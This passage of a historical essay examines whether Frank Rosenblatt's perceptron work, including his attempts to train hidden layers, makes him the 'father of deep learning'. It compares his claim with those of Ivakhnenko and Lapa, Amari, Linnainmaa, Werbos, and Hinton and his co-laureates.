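With all-or-nothing units, every entry in the last column would be zero. In one set of Kesler's networks, the A-units had a threshold of 50 and their incoming weights started at 10. An A-unit with four active inputs receives 40 and stays off. Raising one weight to 10.1 or lowering it to 9.9 leaves the unit off and the error unchanged, so the derivative is zero, even though a larger increase would switch the unit on and perhaps correct the answer. Because small weight changes had no effect on the error, Rosenblatt had to guess which units to switch.

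### The phoneme network

Rosenblatt's most ambitious attempt to train a hidden layer was a five-layer perceptron for recognising speech. It was supposed to discover phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, from training on whole words alone. He also suggested adding layers, so that a network might develop a code for phonemes near the input, one for syllables in the middle and one for words at the end. This is very close to the modern idea that each successive layer learns larger features.

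In the book, Rosenblatt reported promising trials with three phonemes, done by hand with coin tosses, pencil and paper. The network usually formed a phoneme code before it had gone through its six-word vocabulary once. About a dozen non-random rules had not done as well.

Computer simulations, which began in June 1961, were less encouraging. W. Eisner, Rosenblatt and R. Tuttle describe them in the 1963 volume. The simulations used an artificial language with six phonemes, each with 12 variants, and 30 two-phoneme words. The network had 18 S-units, three layers of 200, 5 and 100 A-units, and 5 R-units, which had to produce a different code for each word. The five-unit A-layer was a bottleneck with only 32 possible states, too few for a separate code for each of the 72 variants, so the network had to group them.

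The connections into that layer and the final weights changed during training, while the connections in between were fixed. If adjusting the final weights didn't correct the error on a word, the program randomly changed the earlier connections. Those most often active during errors were the most likely to change.

| Experiment | Variants per phoneme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Three of four networks found a good code after seeing each word once |
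| 2 | 2 | No satisfactory code, and the codes kept changing almost at random |
| 3 | 2 | Too many phonemes received the same code |
| 4 | 2 | Steady improvement, but no complete solution |

The first experiment required no generalisation, since each phoneme always sounded the same. The fourth used a better estimate of which connections caused errors, and the network improved in steps as it found better codes. It broke down near a complete solution because the hidden layer changed faster than the final weights could adjust. Eisner and his colleagues reported "only limited success" and stopped the experiments.

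This network has a depth of 3 by Schmidhuber's count, which includes fixed layers after the first trainable one. It is the best evidence that Rosenblatt attempted deep learning in roughly the modern sense, with hidden features that depend on errors at the output, but it is also good evidence that he had no reliable way to do it.

The three men suggested another method, which Rosenblatt called elastic perturbation. It changes a hidden unit at random, retests the whole network, and keeps the change only if performance improves. This measures the effect of each change but requires a new test every time, whereas backpropagation calculates the effect of all the weights together. The men didn't run enough trials with the phoneme network to judge elastic perturbation.

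### Networks with feedback

Some of Rosenblatt's networks were what we now call recurrent. In a cross-coupled perceptron, the A-units also connected to each other, so activity could circulate and the response to a pattern depended on what came before it. The connections between A-units learned from the order in which patterns appeared, using the same rule as in the four-layer network.

Rosenblatt observed that a fully cross-coupled network behaves like an endless series of layers, with one layer for each moment in time. He used this observation only to compare how different networks behave. Researchers later used the same idea, known as unrolling, to train recurrent networks by backpropagation.

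He also had calculations done on how long a past pattern affects such a network. With high thresholds, the effect of replacing one pattern in a sequence disappears after three or four more patterns. With low thresholds, it can last indefinitely, but the network's state then gives little information about the current pattern.

Trevor Barker's program simulated ten cross-coupled networks of 102 A-units. They received thousands of patterns, each followed by the same pattern shifted by half the width of the retina. The program tested whether a response taught for a new pattern would carry over to its shifted version. All ten networks improved, so the effect was real, but average accuracy peaked below 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

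Rosenblatt used back-coupled perceptrons, which have connections from the R-units back to the A-units, to explain selective attention. Suppose a network has learned to name a shape and its position, and is then shown a triangle at the top and a square at the bottom. If the response "triangle" comes on first, its feedback favours the A-units that were active when the network was trained on triangles at the top. The response "top" is then more likely than "bottom", so the network describes one object instead of mixing the two. A spoken word could direct its attention to either object. Rosenblatt presented these results as predictions from a qualitative analysis.

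These designs anticipated recurrent networks, so Rosenblatt deserves credit for a considerably wider range of ideas. They add less to the case that he is the father of deep learning, because none of them used an output error to calculate how to change the connections between A-units.

### Larger machines with one learning layer

The group's next machine after the Mark I was meant for speech recognition and was called Tobermory, after the talking cat in a story by H. H. Munro. In the 1963 volume, Rosenblatt describes 45 sound filters feeding 80 detectors, each comparing the strength of two signals. Chains of delay circuits turned the detectors' output into 1,600 signals covering up to two seconds of sound. These signals went to a second layer of 1,000 A-units, called A2-units, and then to 12 R-units.

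Tobermory had more layers than the Mark I, but only the connections between its A2-units and R-units could learn. It stored their weights in 12,000 magnetic cores, giving it over 20 times as many adjustable weights as the Mark I. Operators set the earlier connections on a plugboard.

Sherman Chow's simulation in the same volume shows how well this approach could work when the designer knew the task. Chow wanted to find particle collisions, which leave forked tracks in bubble chamber photographs. The network had three hidden layers of 2,160, 240 and 1,000 units. The first contained 40 kinds of small detector for angled lines, repeated across the image, and the second combined detectors of the same kind so that a fork's horizontal position didn't matter. Convolutional networks, now standard for images, have a similar arrangement but learn their detectors, whereas Chow designed his by hand and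 trained only the final weights. On artificial tracks without noise, the network classified 69 of 70 test images correctly.

### Why Rosenblatt did not use gradients

Smooth units were available to Rosenblatt. Kesten's proof used them, and the output of Chow's first two hidden layers rose with their input once it passed the threshold. The book also has a chapter on perceptrons whose units are not all-or-nothing. The missing step was to write the network's total error as a smooth function of all its weights and adjust the weights by following the slope downhill.

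The strongest testimony that Rosenblatt never took this step is Nagy's "no indication" remark at the 2011 symposium. Nagy had worked on Tobermory's memory in these years. He was at the symposium to celebrate Rosenblatt, and had every reason to mention Rosenblatt's use of gradient descent if he knew of any.

The group did know of a device trained in this way. In a note for the 1963 volume, Kesler and Nagy compared Rosenblatt's R-unit with the adaline, a single trainable unit designed by Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff. The adaline's own learning rule follows the slope of the squared error. But their note is about whether an inactive input should count as 0 or −1, and they train both devices with Rosenblatt's error-correction rule.

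Nagy also stressed that the perceptron was primarily a brain model, which helps explain the omission. Rosenblatt judged learning rules partly by whether a brain could use them. He rejected one scheme for rewiring A-units as biologically implausible because it needed three probabilities and an extra stored number for every unit. Nagy thought that if Rosenblatt had considered gradient descent, he might well have found a way to argue that it was biologically plausible.

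Near the end of the book, Rosenblatt concluded that the local information rule was probably "incompatible with an efficient system of reinforcement at the preterminal levels", meaning the layers before the last set of weights. He was wrong, because the chain-rule error signal for a hidden unit depends on the unit's own input, its outgoing weights and the error signals of the units those weights lead to, all of which his rule allows. He had stated the problem in a form that backpropagation solves, but his units had no useful slope and he was not looking for one.

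Rosenblatt also thought that, for a system the size of the human brain, going much beyond three layers of A-units was unlikely to help appreciably, and that harder problems called for examining a scene in several steps.

| Ingredient of modern deep learning | In Rosenblatt's work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers | Present | Four-layer and five-layer designs |
| Learning from labelled examples | Present | Error correction of the final weights |
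| Feedback connections | Present | Cross-coupled and back-coupled perceptrons |
| Hidden layers that learn | Partly present | Learning from sequences or by random correction, with limited results |
| Passing errors back to hidden units | Partly present | Random corrections based on the signs of the final weights |
| Smooth units | Partly present | Used in some analyses and simulations, but not to calculate gradients |
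| Gradient descent by the chain rule | Absent | Nagy's testimony and the procedures themselves |
| A reliable way to train several successive layers | Absent | Failure of the phoneme network on variable sounds |

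## Other claimants and the standards that favour them

Other researchers did find working ways to train several successive layers, starting three years after Rosenblatt's book. Their main advocate is Jürgen Schmidhuber, by whose measure the Mark I has a depth of 1. Schmidhuber called Alexey Ivakhnenko "the father of deep learning" in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* (2015), two years before Tappert made his case at Pace. His *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) still dates successful deep learning to Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa.

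Schmidhuber's fullest account is *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), which he revised in December 2025. He again admits an apparent conflict of interest, so his account deserves most weight where his opponents confirm it. Schmidhuber, his opponents and the prize committees all answer the question Tappert raised, but not in reply to Tappert's paper.

### What Schmidhuber grants and denies Rosenblatt

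Schmidhuber grants that Rosenblatt had multilayer perceptrons in 1958, with fixed random weights in the first layer and an output layer that learned. He adds that other researchers much later renamed this design the "extreme learning machine" without proper credit. He also acknowledges that Rosenblatt wrote about "back-propagating errors" through a hidden layer in 1962.

He denies that this was deep learning. He says that only the last layer of the 1958 networks learned. He also says that Rosenblatt's 1962 procedure was not a working algorithm for deep networks and that modern backpropagation is quite different. The phoneme network's failure on variable sounds supports him on the 1962 procedure. But Rosenblatt also designed a four-layer perceptron with a hidden layer that learned from sequences, so the objection that only the last layer learned does not apply to all his designs.

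Schmidhuber also says that R. D. Joseph had preliminary ideas about training hidden units in 1961, before Rosenblatt's book appeared. Rosenblatt cites his colleague Joseph in the book. Joseph may therefore deserve some credit for posing the problem, but according to Schmidhuber, he had no working algorithm either.

Schmidhuber holds that even the learning in the last layer was not new. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had used it about ten years earlier. The method chooses the weights in a weighted sum to minimize the total squared error, and Schmidhuber regards it as the first neural network that learned. In his view, Rosenblatt's perceptron added a threshold to a method more than 150 years old.

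The comparison is sound for the weighted sum, but the two methods learn differently. Suppose the inputs 0 and 1 should give −1, and the inputs 2 and 20 should give +1. Least squares fits the line $-0.44 + 0.077x$, which misclassifies the input 2 because the extreme value of 20 flattens the line and leaves it negative there. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would classify all four inputs correctly, and the error-correction rule, with an adjustable threshold, is certain to find one. Rosenblatt's guarantee for classification therefore went beyond least squares.

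### Ivakhnenko and Lapa's layer-by-layer method

Ivakhnenko and Lapa, who worked in Soviet Ukraine, have the best claim to the first working method for training many layers. Schmidhuber dates it to 1965. (The date of 1967 in some histories is that of a later book.) They avoided the credit assignment problem by building the network one layer at a time and giving every unit the same target, which is the final answer. In the standard form of the method, each unit takes two inputs, $u$ and $v$, and computes

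$$y = a + bu + cv + d\,uv + e\,u^2 + f\,v^2$$

The network then grows as follows:

1. For each pair of inputs, choose the six coefficients by least squares, so that $y$ comes as close as possible to the desired answer on the training examples.
2. Test the units on a separate set of examples and remove those that predict badly.
3. Keep the surviving units fixed and use their outputs as the inputs to a new layer.
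4. Stop when another layer no longer improves the results on the separate examples.

The numbers of units and layers thus depend on the problem. XOR needs only one unit, with $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. The weights 1, 1 and −2 are the same as in the perceptron that solved XOR, because the product $x_1x_2$ replaces the AND unit.

By 1971 Ivakhnenko had a network with eight layers. Rosenblatt had doubted that going much beyond three layers of A-units would help. In an interview with Serious Science, Schmidhuber calls Ivakhnenko and Lapa's networks the first deep ones that "reliably learned".

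However, the method evaluates each hidden unit by how well it predicts the final answer on its own, so it can miss units that are useful only to later layers. For example, two XOR units in successive layers can compute the parity of three inputs. Whatever the values of any two inputs, the correct answer is "on" half the time, because it also depends on the third. Least squares therefore gives every first-layer unit a constant output of 0.5, which provides the next layer with no information about the inputs. Backpropagation can train the first XOR unit because the unit's error signal depends on how the next layer uses its output.

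It's debatable whether the method meets Schmidhuber's own definition of deep learning as accurate credit assignment across many stages, because no error passes through more than one layer. Still, several successive layers learn features from the data, which Rosenblatt's group never achieved reliably.

### Amari and stochastic gradient descent

In 1967 Shun-ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician and engineer, proposed training all the layers together. His method, stochastic gradient descent, shows the network an example, measures the error $E$ and changes every adjustable weight $w$ by

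$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Each weight thus moves down the slope of the error. The method is "stochastic" because each step uses one or a few examples rather than the whole training set. Rosenblatt's procedure instead chose at random which hidden units to correct.

According to Schmidhuber, Amari and his student Saito tested the method on a five-layer network in which two layers could learn. The network learned to separate classes that a single threshold unit cannot, and it developed useful internal features. Rosenblatt's phoneme network also had five layers and two sets of connections that learned, so Amari's advantage was in the training rule, not the number of layers.

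Amari has a strong claim to have done the first deep learning in the form now in use, with every layer trained together by gradient descent. But the claim rests on a single small experiment, which did not start a wave of similar work. Schmidhuber blames a history that overlooks research outside the English-speaking world, where he says deep learning was thriving in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Linnainmaa, Werbos and efficient backpropagation

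Gradient descent requires the derivative for every weight, and some ways of calculating it are too slow to use. Take a network with five hidden layers of 100 units and one output. A unit in the first hidden layer can affect the output through any of the 100 units in each of the next four layers, so there are $100^4$, or 100 million, separate paths from that unit to the output. Applying the chain rule to each path in turn would be impractical even for this small network.

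Backpropagation avoids the repetition by calculating one error signal for each unit and reusing it for every path through that unit. It works back from the output, using 100 multiplications by weights for the last hidden layer and 10,000 for each of the other four. The error signals for all 500 hidden units take about 40,000 multiplications in total.

Seppo Linnainmaa published this efficient method in 1970 in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Programmers call it the reverse mode of automatic differentiation, and it is the basis of today's main neural network software, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. Linnainmaa has the best claim to the algorithm, but he did not apply it to neural networks.

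Schmidhuber (2014), in *Who invented backpropagation?*, lists precursors from the early 1960s that used gradient descent to reduce errors in systems with many stages. Henry Kelley published a version in control theory in 1960, before Rosenblatt finished his book, so the main idea that Rosenblatt lacked was already in print in another field. Kelley's method passed derivatives back from each stage to the one before, but did not handle links that skip stages or save computation where connections are missing.

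Paul Werbos has the best claim to have brought efficient backpropagation to neural networks, but even people who want to credit the earlier inventors disagree about when he did it. Fortune's *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point* (2024) describes his 1974 doctoral thesis as the groundbreaking work. Schmidhuber wrote in the 2022 version of his history that Werbos proposed applying the method to neural networks in 1982, extending ideas from the thesis. In the 2025 revision, he keeps the 1982 date but adds that the thesis did not yet contain this application.

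### The 1986 paper and the Turing laureates

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation popular, but they did not invent the method. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) states that they "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. The Academy considers it more important that they showed the method could train networks with a hidden layer to do tasks that are impossible without one. They also explained what the hidden units were doing.

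Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams have a better claim than "popularising" suggests, because their 1986 experiments persuaded other researchers to use hidden layers that learn. Experiments were needed because a formula for the derivatives doesn't guarantee that training will produce useful features, as it could stop at a poor solution. Rosenblatt had proved that his procedure would eventually succeed, but it still performed badly in practice.

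They also had better timing. Schmidhuber estimates that computing was about 1,000 times cheaper in 1985 than in 1970. A two-volume book by Rumelhart and James McClelland also gave them a receptive audience. According to UC San Diego, the book promoted interest in neural networks when many scholars had dismissed them.

Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, then helped make deep networks practical. The Academy credits LeCun and Bengio with advancing convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. From the mid-1990s several American banks used LeCun's version to read handwritten digits on cheques.

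Networks with many densely connected layers remained difficult to train until the 2000s. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method called pre-training that got round this problem. Each layer in turn learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below, and so picked up structures such as corners in images. Backpropagation then adjusted the whole network using labelled examples. The Academy calls the resulting networks a milestone towards deep learning.

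Schmidhuber disputes the originality of much of this work. He traces convolutional networks to Kunihiko Fukushima in 1979, as the Academy also does, and says Wei Zhang and colleagues trained one by backpropagation in 1988, before LeCun. He points out that Ivakhnenko trained networks of comparable depth layer by layer 35 years before Hinton did. He also says pre-training proved unnecessary for important applications, because his colleague Dan Cireşan trained deep networks by plain backpropagation on graphics processors in 2010. These objections weaken the laureates' claims to be first more than their claims to influence.

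### Hinton's reply

The argument became a public quarrel in 2020, when Schmidhuber published a critique of the press release for Hinton's 2019 Honda Prize. He listed six attributions in it that he considered false or misleading, including the invention of backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's answer on Reddit: "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation."

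Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the 1986 authors had failed to cite their predecessors because they did not know the history. What he did claim was to have clearly shown that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which in his view made it popular. Press reports that called him its inventor were "completely wrong", he said. (Synced itself credits the 1986 paper with proposing the term, although Rosenblatt had used "back-propagating" in 1962 for his own procedure.)

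Schmidhuber and Hinton thus agree on the main point about priority. Schmidhuber has written that a method's inventor should get credit for inventing it and its populariser for popularising it, and Hinton asks for roughly the populariser's credit. They disagree about how much that credit is worth, and about whether the failure to cite earlier work was an innocent mistake that the authors have done enough to correct.

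### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

In October 2024 the Academy awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to John Hopfield and Hinton. The citation honours "foundational discoveries and inventions" that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks, and mentions neither deep learning nor backpropagation. The Academy's background document gives most space to Hopfield's 1982 network, which stores patterns as memories, and to the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others developed by adding random behaviour and hidden units to Hopfield's design.

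The Boltzmann machine is an odd basis for calling Hinton the father of deep learning. The Academy says it was initially of limited practical use, and Hinton described it in an interview for the University of Edinburgh as "a great idea that never worked that well". It contributed to deep learning mainly through a simplified version, which he used for pre-training.

The prize also widened the dispute. Schmidhuber argues that Amari had published the basic equations of Hopfield's network in 1972, and in March 2025 he replied to Bradford's notice of an *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025) by calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism". Plagiarism is a much more serious charge than failing to cite, and evidence that Amari published first does not establish it, because Hopfield could have rediscovered the equations independently. The Academy does list Amari's 1972 paper among earlier work on recurrent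 networks.

In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports Werbos, arguing that marketing an idea well does not give someone priority, just as Voltaire's promotion of Newton's discoveries in Europe did not make them his own. When someone made a similar complaint on a mailing list discussing the prize, one researcher replied that the award was for the Boltzmann machine, not for backpropagation.

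The Academy's history of the work behind the Nobel Prize gives Rosenblatt limited credit. It credits him with a three-layer network whose final weights were adjustable, but does not mention his attempts to train hidden layers. It also says that his system had trouble with XOR, although the three-layer network it describes can solve XOR with suitable A-units. The history does not mention Ivakhnenko, who, like Rosenblatt, had been called the father of deep learning.

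### How the answer depends on the standard

| Standard of credit | Strongest claim | Rosenblatt's position |
|---|---|---|
| First trainable network | Legendre and Gauss if least squares counts; otherwise Rosenblatt has a strong claim | Schmidhuber notes an earlier perceptron-like device by Farley and Clark |
| First attempt to train hidden layers | Joseph and Rosenblatt | Proposed several methods, with limited results |
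| First working method for many layers | Ivakhnenko and Lapa, 1965 | No reliable method |
| First multilayer network trained by stochastic gradient descent | Amari and Saito, 1967–68 | Did not use gradients |
| First efficient backpropagation | Linnainmaa, 1970; Werbos for neural networks | Used the name for a different procedure |
| Greatest influence on current practice | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, followed by the Turing laureates | Began much of the research that they revived |

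Most of these standards could be reasonable ways to define "father". A person can found a line of research without solving its hardest problem, which helps Rosenblatt's case. But "of deep learning" points to training several layers, which favours Ivakhnenko and Lapa or Amari. Influence is the hardest standard to measure, because popular methods attract more citations, which later writers then treat as proof of who mattered.

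One response is to give no one the title. A contributor to another mailing-list discussion, *"Experienced" history of Neural Networks*, argued that it is "very tricky" to name a father or a godfather because much of the basis for today's algorithms is decades old, and recent progress comes more from faster computers, cheaper memory and large amounts of data. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, Hinton also described his Nobel Prize as recognition of a large community, and thanked Rumelhart and Sejnowski as his main mentors.

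The history supports this view, since the people who supplied deep learning's main ingredients worked in different countries and often did not know of each other. Oriol Vinyals, a researcher at Google DeepMind, went further during the 2020 quarrel by suggesting that credit go to ideas instead of people. That would end the dispute over who the father is, but it would also leave no way to correct the record for someone like Linnainmaa, whose method is far better known than he is.

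Institutions are unlikely to stop using such titles. Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), which announced that the Tokyo company had hired Schmidhuber as an adviser, described him as "universally recognized as the father of modern AI".
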